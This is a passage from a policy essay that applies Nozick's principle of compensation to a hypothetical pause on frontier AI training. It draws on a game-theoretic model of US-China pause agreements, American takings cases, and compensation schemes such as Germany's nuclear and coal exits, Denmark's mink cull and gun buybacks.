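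In the AI Futures Project's scenario, Plan A, the United States and China cooperate on a temporary pause of frontier research, according to Semafor. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary by a writer who contributed to the plan, other countries would agree to follow the rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of future AI wealth. He calls this "a nice gesture", since few of those countries could do much with AI alone.

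Under Nozick's principle, part of the offer could be a debt. If the rules leave the French researcher unable to earn a living, the people who imposed them owe her enough to live normally. A data centre near Lyon helps her only if it gives her a job. Anything beyond what she is owed is payment for France's agreement, and a generous payment would tempt governments to announce frontier programmes in order to be paid to abandon them.

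### People who are not yet born

If a pause prevented human extinction, most of the beneficiaries might be people who don't exist yet. They can't forbid anything or buy protection from anybody, so they owe nothing under Nozick's conditions. A government could still make them pay by borrowing the money for compensation and leaving them the debt.

When Nozick rejects the principle of fairness, he grants that people alive now benefit from the work of countless people who died long ago, but he denies that this creates a "general floating debt" that society may collect. By the same reasoning, people born after a pause would not owe compensation for it just because they benefited from it. If the government borrowed to fund compensation, most of the taxpayers repaying a ten-year loan would have been adults when the pause began, and many would have voted for it, but a hundred-year loan would fall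 almost entirely on people who had no say.

Someone who owes her existence to a pause could hardly resent paying a few dollars towards it, but that doesn't seem enough to justify charging her. The man who throws books into people's houses could use much the same argument to demand payment for a very good book. The harder problem is that people alive now may not think it worth paying the whole cost of a pause that mostly protects later generations. Nozick's check then counts against the pause, because it gives weight to the unborn only so far as living people care about them. This would hardly matter at 39 cents each, but if the owners had to be paid in full, it could decide whether there was a pause at all.

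### What Washington and Beijing could trade

The United States and China have not agreed to limit training. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that in September 2026 they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

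Donald Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, although no written statement included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump still opposes any rules that would "stifle" the technology. None of this stops a company from training a model, so there is nobody to compensate.

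The same governments are also bargaining over trade, however. The Straits Times reported that they plan to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that the United States has licensed some sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, though Bessent says Washington will restrict advanced ones. Either tariffs or chips could become part of an agreement on pacing.

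Nozick argues that people may forbid a dangerous driver to drive without buying his agreement. The same may be true in principle between two countries, but neither government can forbid the other to train models without risking war. A pause needs both governments' agreement, so each can ask for something in return.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) helps show what a payment might achieve. It models two rival countries that agree to pause, though either can secretly go on training. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that starts cheating later catches up faster. In the main example, the lagging country needs 12 months to overtake the paused leader if it cheats at the start, and less than six if it cheats two years later. As this time shrinks, inspections have to become more intensive, and eventually they cost more than either country gains from the pause. With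 Gan's figures, the agreement can hold until month 18.9.

It lasts only until month 10.8 if the leader would win 55 per cent of the control at stake in a race, rather than half. The follower then has less reason to worry about losing the pause, because it gets less out of it. Gan measures gains in arbitrary units. Compared with a race, the pause is worth 1.44 to the follower and 1.56 to the leader, while cheating without an answer from the leader is worth 2.32 to the follower. The agreement holds as long as overtaking takes at least

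27 × ln(2.32 / 1.44) / 1.44 ≈ 8.9 months,

where 27 is the assumed cost of inspection and the last 1.44 is the smaller of the two countries' gains.

The example has no payment between the countries, but adding one is simple. Suppose the leader gives the follower 0.2 units on condition that it doesn't cheat. The follower's gain from the pause rises to 1.64 and the leader's falls to 1.36, so the limit becomes

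27 × ln(2.32 / 1.64) / 1.36 ≈ 6.9 months.

The agreement can then last until about month 18.9 again. The leader gives up an eighth of its gain and gets eight more months. Gan says that the values assigned to the two countries aren't based on evidence, so the size of the payment means little. But the calculation shows that a payment could be worth making even when nobody owes it.

Paying in advanced chips could defeat the purpose. In the model, a follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader could overtake it in 4.4 months instead of 12. At the assumed cost of inspection, no agreement could then begin. Tariff cuts don't have this drawback. A cut of ten percentage points on $30 billion of goods would save importers up to $3 billion a year.

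But that money would go to people who make, sell and buy ordinary goods. Nozick thinks only individuals can bear a loss, so cheaper exports for a Chinese furniture maker don't compensate a Chinese researcher who can't pay her rent. Strictly, the publics of both countries would be forbidding researchers in both to work, and would jointly owe compensation to all of them. It would be far simpler for the treaty to require each government to compensate its own people.

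### Paying in kind

Nozick allows people who impose a ban to provide a service instead of money. They may remove part of the disadvantage this way and pay cash only for the rest. They may also charge the person under the ban for the service, up to what the forbidden activity would have cost him, provided that this is no more than the service's price.

Take the driver whose taxis would cost $9,000 a year and whose car would have cost $6,000. If the town can drive him in its own minibus for $7,000 and charges him the $6,000, it spends $1,000 on him instead of $3,000. (Nozick adds, to his own surprise, that people forbidden to do something because they lack liability insurance could buy the insurance with their compensation and carry on, though no insurer could cover an AI catastrophe.)

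**Paid safety research** would suit researchers who can't find other work, though a founder with large debts may need something else. At an assumed salary of $150,000, employing the 265 researchers in the earlier estimate would cost about $40 million a year, not counting their computers. That is three times what the public would owe them in cash, so hiring them makes sense only if the public wants the research. It probably should, because a pause makes people safer only if somebody uses the time to learn. In Gan's model, an agreement also lasts until month 25.5 instead of 18.9 if the follower verifiably matches the leader's safety research. If the work keeps a laboratory open, the cook also keeps his job, although the principle doesn't entitle him to compensation.

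**Public purchase of computing time** could help her. Suppose she has personally guaranteed her start-up's $2 million computer lease. A government that took over the lease would spend $2 million, free her from the debt and get computers for safety research. The same policy would compensate a large laboratory poorly. The laboratory in the earlier estimate had $8 billion of capacity that it couldn't cancel, and buying a year of it would cost about 600 times what the public owed the researchers. Nearly all the benefit would go to owners who are not disadvantaged. The government might still want those computers for safety research, but it should then judge the purchase as it would any other.

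**Permitting narrow medical systems** would help patients at less public expense than paying them compensation. In the earlier example, replacing Ben's diagnostic service cost the public $3,000 a year, or $1.5 billion for 500,000 patients. If the service stayed open under inspection, patients would keep paying for their own subscriptions and the public would pay only for inspectors. Even if inspection cost $100 million a year, the public would save $1.4 billion. This narrows the ban instead of compensating for it, but Ben would keep his service. It would also preserve some of Anna's hope of a treatment, though the principle gives her no claim to one.

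Existing proposals leave room for this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China restrict large-scale training and dangerous research while keeping today's beneficial applications. Plan A would also let companies keep using AI for business inside monitored data centres, according to Astral Codex Ten. The exemption would require paying inspectors, and it could also let dangerous systems through. A company could call a general frontier model a medical one, so inspectors would have to test what each system can do.

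Retraining is worth considering when nobody knows how long a pause will last. If a one-year course costs $30,000 and the researcher needs another $50,000 to live on, the public spends $80,000 and she leaves with a skill she can legally use. For a six-month pause, it would be cheaper to pay her $25,000 and let her return to her old job. A course doesn't help a foreign researcher who must leave the country when she loses her job. Extending her visa would cost almost nothing and would let her stay. Some people would prefer cash to any of these services, so the government should let them take the money they are owed instead.

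**Priority when the pause ends** would cost the treasury nothing. The government could let a start-up that had to stop training resume three months before everybody else. A founder who had lost her living might raise money from investors because of this head start, but until she did, it would give her no income. Most of the advantage would go to shareholders, who had no claim to compensation.

The cost would fall on the companies that had to wait. By the earlier calculation, three extra months would cost the owners of a laboratory worth $1.4 trillion about $33 billion. Because the extra wait would have nothing to do with safety, Nozick's reason for keeping compensation small wouldn't apply, and the laboratory could fairly ask for more than he allows people whom the public stops because they are dangerous. A start-up with only three months' lead would also have a strong reason to hurry. Plan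 A has the United States and China raise their limits on capability together, which avoids this race between the two countries. A government that wanted to avoid a race among its own companies would have to let them restart together and help the founder in some other way.

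## What courts and governments have paid for past bans

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use "without just compensation". Like Nozick's right to forbid, this is a conditional permission. The government may take a farmer's field for a road if it pays him, normally the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. Much as under Nozick's principle, the farmer can't charge a monopolist's price, however badly the government needs the field.

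A ban is harder to classify, because the owner keeps his property and loses only a use of it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Takings Decisions of the U.S. Supreme Court*, early courts asked only whether such a restriction fell within a state's general power to protect the public, and usually upheld it. Courts now ask first whether the ban has destroyed all economic use of the property. If it hasn't, they weigh three factors.

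### Two empty lots on a beach

The leading case on total loss is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992). In 1986 David Lucas paid $975,000 for two lots on a barrier island, where he meant to build houses like those next door. Two years later the state barred him from building anything permanent and habitable there. A trial court found that the lots had become worthless and awarded him about $1.2 million, but South Carolina's highest court reversed the award because the law prevented serious harm to the public.

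The U.S. Supreme Court held that the state court was wrong to rely on this "harmful or noxious uses" principle. Justice Antonin Scalia's opinion pointed out that the law could accurately be described either as preventing harm to the beach or as giving the public a nature reserve. Nozick had the same difficulty with the first version of his Principle of Compensation. Scalia instead looked at what the owner had left. If a law leaves the owner with nothing, the state must pay unless the owner never had a right to the forbidden use.

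South Carolina eventually bought the lots for more than $1.5 million, including interest and legal fees, and then sold them for building. This illustrates Nozick's check on bad bans, because the state stopped trying to keep the beach empty once it had to pay to do so. But the payment doesn't match Nozick's measure of compensation. Lucas received the value of what he had lost, and nobody asked whether he could still earn a living. He probably could, since he had been able to spend $975,000 on the two lots.

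A developer of frontier AI would find it hard to use this rule, because a pause on training leaves its computers, offices and existing models in use. Even a start-up with no product could rent out its computers. Scalia also limited the rule's reach beyond land, and an unfinished model is much more like a factory's stock than like land. He wrote that the owner of other property, in a field the state regulates closely, should know that new rules "might even render his property economically worthless".

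### The tower above Grand Central

Most claims therefore depend on *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978). The company that owned Grand Central Terminal wanted to build an office tower of more than 50 storeys on top of it, and a developer had promised at least $3 million a year in rent once the tower was finished. The city had made the station a landmark and refused permission. As Annenberg Classroom's *Takings Clause* explains, the Supreme Court found no taking because the limits had not deprived the owner of all benefit from the station as an investment. The owner could still run trains and rent out shops, as it had for 65 years, and could transfer some of its unused building rights to nearby sites.

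FindLaw's *Regulatory Takings* lists the factors the Court laid out: the rule's economic impact on the owner, how far it interferes with distinct expectations the owner backed with investment, and the character of the government's action. A physical invasion, for instance, counts heavily against the government.

The station's owner was in much the same position as Nozick's manufacturer, and so is a laboratory that may still sell its existing models. The size of the laboratory's loss would not help its claim either. In *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915), a Los Angeles brickmaker lost his claim even though a ban on making bricks cut the value of his land by more than 92 per cent, from about $800,000 to $60,000. A one-year pause would cost the owners of the $1.4 trillion laboratory about 9 per cent of its value, discounting at 10 per cent a year. At that rate, a pause would have to last more than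 14 years to cost them three-quarters.

The company's expectations are its better argument. *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026) argues that when an industry's rules are still new, a developer can't reasonably assume that no more will follow. Hattingh is writing about disclosure, though, and a rule requiring a company to publish a summary is easier to foresee than one that stops its main work. A company that signed computing contracts after Washington expressly disclaimed compulsory licensing would have a stronger case than one that merely hoped for favourable rules. It would still have to overcome the other two factors, since a safety rule that binds the whole industry is very different from a seizure.

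### Thirty-two months at Lake Tahoe

American courts have considered a temporary halt to building. Run-off from new houses was feeding algae in Lake Tahoe and clouding its famously clear water. From August 1981 to April 1984, the regional planning agency stopped almost all building on the most sensitive land while it drew up a plan. Those who sued included about 400 owners of vacant lots, most of whom wanted a retirement or holiday home. No single house would have spoiled the lake, but many together could, and Rabinowitz thinks Nozick can't handle this kind of accumulated danger.

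In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council, Inc. v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), landowners argued that any ban on all economic use is a taking, however short it is. Six of the nine justices disagreed, holding that a moratorium is sometimes a taking and that courts must apply the *Penn Central* factors to each case. The trial court had already ruled against the owners on those factors, noting that people around the lake held a lot for an average of 25 years before building, and the owners had not appealed that ruling.

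The majority also worried that paying compensation for every delay would "encourage hasty decisionmaking". This is a serious objection to Nozick's check. A cost that rises every month may deter a bad ban, but it also pushes a government to end a good one early. That pressure could defeat the purpose of an AI pause meant to give safety researchers time. The pressure is small under Nozick's own measure and very large under full compensation.

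The majority said that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve special scepticism. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting, thought it had made too much of the word "temporary". By his count the Tahoe owners had been unable to build for almost six years, whereas the supposedly permanent ban in *Lucas* had lasted less than two. He had a point, and governments could exploit the distinction. If legislators passed a pause of fixed length and renewed it three times, the government might owe nothing, whereas it might owe compensation for an open-ended ban that lasted just as long.

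The majority reasoned that a temporary ban can't make land worthless, because the land recovers its value when the ban ends. That reasoning doesn't hold for a frontier model, which loses its value as newer models replace it. Within about five months, Anthropic had replaced the models that Washington restricted in June 2026, so a finished model that had to wait 32 months would be obsolete when it was released. A company could argue that, for this one asset, the pause was permanent. But courts usually look at the owner's property as a whole, and would probably answer that the company still had everything else. A moratorium on building data centres would be a much closer match, since it concerns land and permits.

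Since *First English Evangelical Lutheran Church v. Los Angeles County* (1987), a government whose temporary rule amounts to a taking must pay for the period the rule was in force, even if it has repealed the rule.

### Nuisances, breweries and reactors on a fault

Under an exception in *Lucas* that matters for dangerous technology, a state owes nothing, even for a total loss, if the owner never had the right to do what the state forbids. The U.S. Supreme Court said that to rely on this exception, South Carolina had to identify "background principles of nuisance and property law" that already prohibited Lucas's houses. Nuisance law lets neighbours stop someone from using property in a way that injures them. A legislature can't create the exception merely by declaring a use harmful.

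Scalia gave two examples of owners who would receive no compensation. One wants to fill a lake bed, which would flood other people's land. The other owns a nuclear power station and must remove it after learning that it sits on an earthquake fault. The second owner has done nothing wrong, and the earthquake may never come. Scalia added that new knowledge may make a previously permissible use unlawful.

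Supporters of a pause could compare the AI industry to a building found to sit on an earthquake fault. The company would reply that a judge would not have stopped its training run at a neighbour's request, since courts are reluctant to forbid a nuisance before it happens unless the harm is very likely. Experts' disagreement about the risk would help the company. It would need to win this argument only if it had first shown a total loss.

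Under Nozick's principle, as under American law, a large utility with other power stations would get no compensation in the reactor case. If the owner were a person whose whole living depended on the reactor, Nozick would probably say that the people made safer owed the owner something, but American law would still require no compensation.

*Mugler v. Kansas* (1887) is older and more favourable to governments. Peter Mugler built a brewery in Salina in 1877, when brewing was legal. Kansas then voted to prohibit alcohol, and his building, worth $10,000 as a brewery, was worth no more than $2,500 for anything else. The Supreme Court held that the state owed him nothing, because banning a use of property isn't a taking if valid legislation declares that use harmful to health, morals or safety.

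In his dissent in *Lucas*, Justice Harry Blackmun pointed out that U.S. Supreme Court precedent had never required a common-law nuisance before a state could ban a use of property without compensation. Mugler's brewery wasn't one, and the Court had left it to the legislature to decide what public safety required. His reading of *Mugler* seems right, but the two decisions are compatible because Mugler kept a quarter of his property's value and Lucas kept none.

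A government defending a pause would cite *Mugler* first, because the case involved a lawful business, a newly feared danger and an owner who had invested before the law changed. Nozick would have wanted Kansas to leave Mugler alone because beer mostly harms people who choose to drink it, a reason that doesn't extend to AI. If the danger had been of a kind that others may forbid, he would have asked whether a brewer could find other work, which the Court did not consider.

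### Trade secrets and the xAI case

Much of AI companies' wealth is in trade secrets, which are valuable because competitors don't have them. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a pesticide maker objected when the Environmental Protection Agency used its test data to assess rivals' products. Monsanto said it had spent more than $23 million producing the data. The Court held that trade secrets can be property, and that using data submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the statute promised confidentiality, could be a taking. Using data submitted later could not be a taking, because the company knew the terms when it applied.

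Compensation in *Monsanto* therefore depended on a broken promise. A pause on training breaks no such promise unless somebody has made one, and it doesn't disclose a company's secrets, though they may lose value as knowledge spreads. But if officials enforcing a pause had to examine a company's methods, and those methods then became public, the company could have a claim even though the ban itself gave it none.

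*AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026) describes the only case in which a court struck down a whole statute for taking trade secrets. Massachusetts required tobacco companies to disclose what was in their products, and in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* a federal appeals court voided the law. One judge in the majority applied the total-loss rule, reasoning that publishing a secret destroys it completely. The other said that rule covers only land, but found that the law failed the *Penn Central* test.

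Musser thinks the law's worst mistake was to offer the companies no way to claim compensation. The scheme in *Monsanto* sent disputes over value to arbitration, and the Court did not strike it down. A pause law could likewise include a tribunal for claims, so that a judge who found the law had gone too far could order payment and leave the ban in place. Nozick's conditional right also needs such a mechanism, since people who may forbid an act only if they pay must have a way to pay. Musser, a law student who previously worked on AI policy, says he is managing risk, not predicting decisions. He also notes that governments can sometimes take property without payment in an emergency, and that states have more freedom when they protect public health.

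The test case so far is a lawsuit over California's AB 2013 by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which has since become SpaceXAI. The law requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data, including its sources and when they collected it. The company sued on 29 December 2025, arguing among other things that the law would take its trade secrets, and published a short summary the next day.

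On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret, but the company had offered generalities about the industry and never alleged that its own datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive. Hattingh had expected the trade secret claim to run into trouble because, he argues, a company can admit that it filters its data without revealing the filter. He thinks the company has a better argument against applying the law to models released since 2022, because a developer can't go back and keep a model out of the Californian market four years ago.

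The company appealed. At the hearing on 18 November, the judges seemed doubtful about its case, according to *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026). *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) found no published decision by 28 November. The duty to disclose remains in force, and the appeal concerns only temporary relief, so a ruling may leave the takings question open. Whatever the ruling, the case is a weak guide to a pause, because California required the company to disclose information about its training data but let it carry on training.

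### When a developer has something to lose

A pause would often stop a model before it is trained, and it isn't obvious that a company owns anything at that stage. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, discuss the question under a different part of the Constitution, the right to fair procedure before the government deprives someone of property. They think courts are unlikely to find that a developer has a protected interest in a model that doesn't yet exist. They rely on *Board of Regents v. Roth*, in which a lecturer on a one-year contract had no right to a hearing when his university didn't renew it. He needed "a legitimate claim of entitlement" to the job, and hoping for another year wasn't enough.

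They concede that by the time training begins, a company has designed the model and spent heavily on preparation, and that these sunk costs might create an entitlement. They add that the Takings Clause may still require payment for this kind of investment, but they leave that question aside. They advise legislators to state exactly when an entitlement begins and to issue licences that lapse unless renewed. A government that followed this advice would have promised companies less, so it would owe them less later.

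Georgia suspended the licence of any uninsured motorist involved in an accident who couldn't put up money to cover possible claims. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the driver was a clergyman who served three rural communities by car, and a child had ridden her bicycle into the side of it. The Supreme Court held that Georgia had to give him a hearing on whether he might be liable before it took his licence. He is very like Nozick's driver, since he needed the car for his work and may have been no danger to anyone. But the Constitution entitled him only to a hearing, and if he had lost the hearing, nobody would have owed him compensation such as taxi fares.

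### Taking half the shares

Senator Sanders's plan to take half the stock of the major AI companies, by contrast, would be a taking. The Volokh Conspiracy argued in June 2026 that the size of the share makes no difference. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter*, the Supreme Court found a taking when New York made a landlord give up a little space on her building for cable television equipment. Sanders's description of the measure as a one-time tax doesn't change this, since he wants control of the companies as well as their money.

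If the government took half of the $1.4 trillion laboratory, it would have to pay the owners $700 billion. Even if it took a single share, it would owe for that share. But it would probably owe nothing for a one-year pause that cost the same owners $127 billion.

Two wartime cases show the same division. In 1943 the government took over the Pewee Coal Company's mine for more than five months to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court later held that this was a taking, and the company received $2,241.46 for its losses. In October 1942 the War Production Board ordered the country's non-essential gold mines to stop work, hoping their miners and equipment would move to essential war work. The order lasted almost 33 months. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the Court held that the government owed the owners nothing, because it had closed the mines without taking possession of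 them.

The gold-mine order is probably the nearest American equivalent to a frontier AI pause. It stopped an entire industry by command, for a limited time, and left the owners their property. But nobody thought that gold mining endangered the neighbours, so Nozick's principle doesn't apply to it, and a judge might treat the order as a special case because it was a measure of total war. Another difference is that the mines that reopened in 1945 had the same ore to dig, whereas a laboratory could lose its lead during a pause.

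Nozick's small payment wouldn't be enough for a seizure either, because a government that took shares would gain much more than safety. The same would be true if it offered to lift a pause early for any company that handed over some stock. The Volokh Conspiracy notes that the Trump administration has already used pressure and subsidies to acquire stakes in firms such as Intel, and describes this method as less plainly unconstitutional than Sanders's.

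### Germany's reactors

Other countries have paid compensation for bans that American courts would probably uphold without requiring any. Germany's nuclear exit is the most instructive example because its purpose was safety. A 2002 law capped the electricity each reactor could still produce. In late 2010 a new government extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years. The Fukushima accident happened three months later, and Germany then reversed the extension, closed eight reactors and set final closing dates for the rest.

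In December 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the closures. It held that they weren't an expropriation, since the state had acquired nothing, and that legislators could respond to Fukushima even without evidence that German reactors had become more dangerous. But it ruled that the state owed compensation for electricity from the 2002 allowances that Vattenfall and RWE could no longer produce in their own groups' reactors, and for money that companies had spent in reliance on the 2010 extension before the government cancelled it. The companies were owed nothing for the loss of the extension itself, because they had not done anything to earn it.

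After years of further argument, the government and four companies settled in March 2021 for about €2.43 billion. The state paid €33.22 for each megawatt-hour of lost allowance, which implies a total loss of about 69 million megawatt-hours.

| Company | Lost allowances (€ million) | Wasted investment (€ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Vattenfall | 1,425 | 0 |
| RWE | 860 | 20 |
| EnBW | 0 | 80 |
| E.ON | 0 | 42.5 |

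The court's reasoning is closer to Nozick's than anything in American law. It objected partly because RWE and Vattenfall, unlike their competitors, could not use up their allowances, and it didn't require the state to compensate them for the full value of their losses. But the court compared companies with each other, while Nozick's test is whether a person can still live normally. The settlement also ended Vattenfall's claim for more than €4 billion before an international tribunal, so bargaining power surely affected the final sum.

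The German state owed so much because in 2002 it had specified how much electricity each reactor could sell. AI companies have no comparable allowance, because no law gives them a right to train their next model. If Congress licensed them to train models up to a certain level and then cancelled the licences, the German case would become a much better precedent for the companies.

In March 2011, before the permanent closures, the government ordered the seven oldest reactors to shut for three months while experts reviewed safety. Courts later found that the state of Hesse had acted unlawfully when it closed RWE's two reactors at Biblis, partly because it hadn't heard the company first. RWE demanded €235 million. E.ON demanded about €380 million for its own reactors, but a court in Hanover dismissed the claim in 2016 because the company hadn't challenged the order at the time. A three-month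 safety pause can produce claims in the hundreds of millions, but RWE's claim was plausible because the order was illegal, and a government that had followed the right procedure would have faced much less legal risk.

### Germany's coal plants

Coal was different because the government negotiated. Under a 2020 law that ends coal power by 2038 at the latest, RWE was to receive €2.6 billion for closing its lignite plants, and LEAG, which operates in eastern Germany, up to €1.75 billion. The companies gave up their right to sue. European competition officials questioned whether the state should pay for profits that the plants might not have made, because carbon permits were getting more expensive. For LEAG they later accepted a formula under which about €1.2 billion covered costs such as restoring the land, and the rest depended on whether the plants would have been profitable. This is close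 to full compensation, but it tries to subtract what the owner would have lost anyway.

The government held auctions for plants burning hard coal. Owners named the price at which they would close, and the cheapest offers won. In the first round, in 2020, the owners of 11 plants with a combined capacity of 4,788 megawatts accepted about €317 million, or roughly €66,000 per megawatt, against a permitted maximum of €165,000. Owners knew that if they held out too long, the state would order their plants closed and pay nothing.

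The auctions are an example of the price competition that Nozick thought possible when only some people need to be restrained. They worked because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, so it didn't matter which coal plants closed. An auction would fail if every frontier laboratory had to stop, but it might work for a more limited goal, such as cutting the total computing power used for training by a third.

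Under the exit law, coal workers aged 58 or over who lost their jobs could also draw an allowance for up to five years, until their pensions began. The state set aside up to €4.8 billion for this. Nozick's principle explains this payment better than any other in these schemes, because it goes to people who would find it hard to earn a living after the ban and stops when they no longer need it. An AI pause could use the same design, though a 30-year-old machine-learning researcher needs such an allowance much less than a 58-year-old miner.

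### Denmark's mink

On 4 November 2020 the Danish prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, announced that farmers must kill every mink in the country, 15 million or more. The coronavirus was spreading on the farms, and scientists feared that a variant from the mink would make vaccines less effective. The government soon admitted that it had no legal power to order the killing of healthy animals outside the infected areas. Parliament later granted that power and banned mink farming, at first until the end of 2021 and then for another year.

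An agreement in January 2021 set compensation at up to 18.8 billion kroner, about €2.5 billion. It covered the animals and, for farmers who gave up the business, the lost value of buildings and equipment that could still have earned money. Feed suppliers and other firms that depended heavily on mink could also claim. If the full amount had gone to the roughly 1,200 farmers, they would have received an average of more than 15 million kroner each.

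The mink farmers are much like the people in Nozick's examples. They did something ordinary in their part of the country, most of them would never have infected anyone with a dangerous variant, and the state stopped them to protect everybody else. Many had large debts and no other trade, so under Nozick's principle the state would have owed some of them a good deal. But Denmark paid farmers for lost earning power whether or not they were in need, and it also paid suppliers, whose own work had not been banned. The state was embarrassed that it had lacked the legal authority to stop the farmers, which may have strengthened their position.

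The scheme also let farmers choose between compensation for closing permanently and a smaller payment for suspending their business until the ban ended. Only about a dozen chose to suspend, so the compensation turned a temporary ban into the permanent closure of nearly the whole industry. A government that offered frontier start-ups the value of their businesses would probably get the same result. Paying people a living during the pause, as Nozick's measure suggests, would keep them available to return.

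### Guns with and without payment

In April 1996 a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. Within two weeks Australia's governments agreed to ban most semi-automatic rifles and shotguns, and over the following year they bought back about 640,000 guns for about A$304 million, an average of A$475 each. Officials paid a listed price for each type of gun. The federal government funded the buyback by adding 0.2 percentage points to the income-tax levy for public health care for one year, so taxpayers contributed whether or not they had owned a gun or supported the ban.

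Australia's constitution requires "just terms" when the federal government acquires property, and the guns went to the state for destruction. The price lists compensated owners for lost value, so a collector who never fired his rifle received as much as a farmer who used it every week. Nozick would have paid the collector nothing, but there was a practical reason to pay him. Several states had kept no register of rifles, so the police didn't know who had them, and owners who could hide their rifles had bargaining power. Frontier laboratories have less, because a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city is hard to hide.

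In 2018 the US Justice Department issued a rule banning bump stocks, devices that let a rifle fire almost as fast as a machine gun. A man had used them to kill 58 people at a Las Vegas concert the year before. Officials estimated that Americans owned between 280,000 and 520,000 bump stocks. Owners had 90 days to destroy them or hand them in, and the government paid nothing. Some owners sued, but a federal appeals court held in 2021 that they had lost no property right, because Congress had long prohibited machine guns and the department was entitled to decide that bump stocks counted as machine guns.

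Three years later, in *Garland v. Cargill*, the Supreme Court decided that a bump stock isn't a machine gun and struck the rule down. The government had avoided paying by arguing that owners never had a right to keep their bump stocks, and the decision showed that this was wrong. Under Nozick's principle, it would have owed them nothing whether or not they had that right, since a person without a bump stock can do everything that other people ordinarily do.
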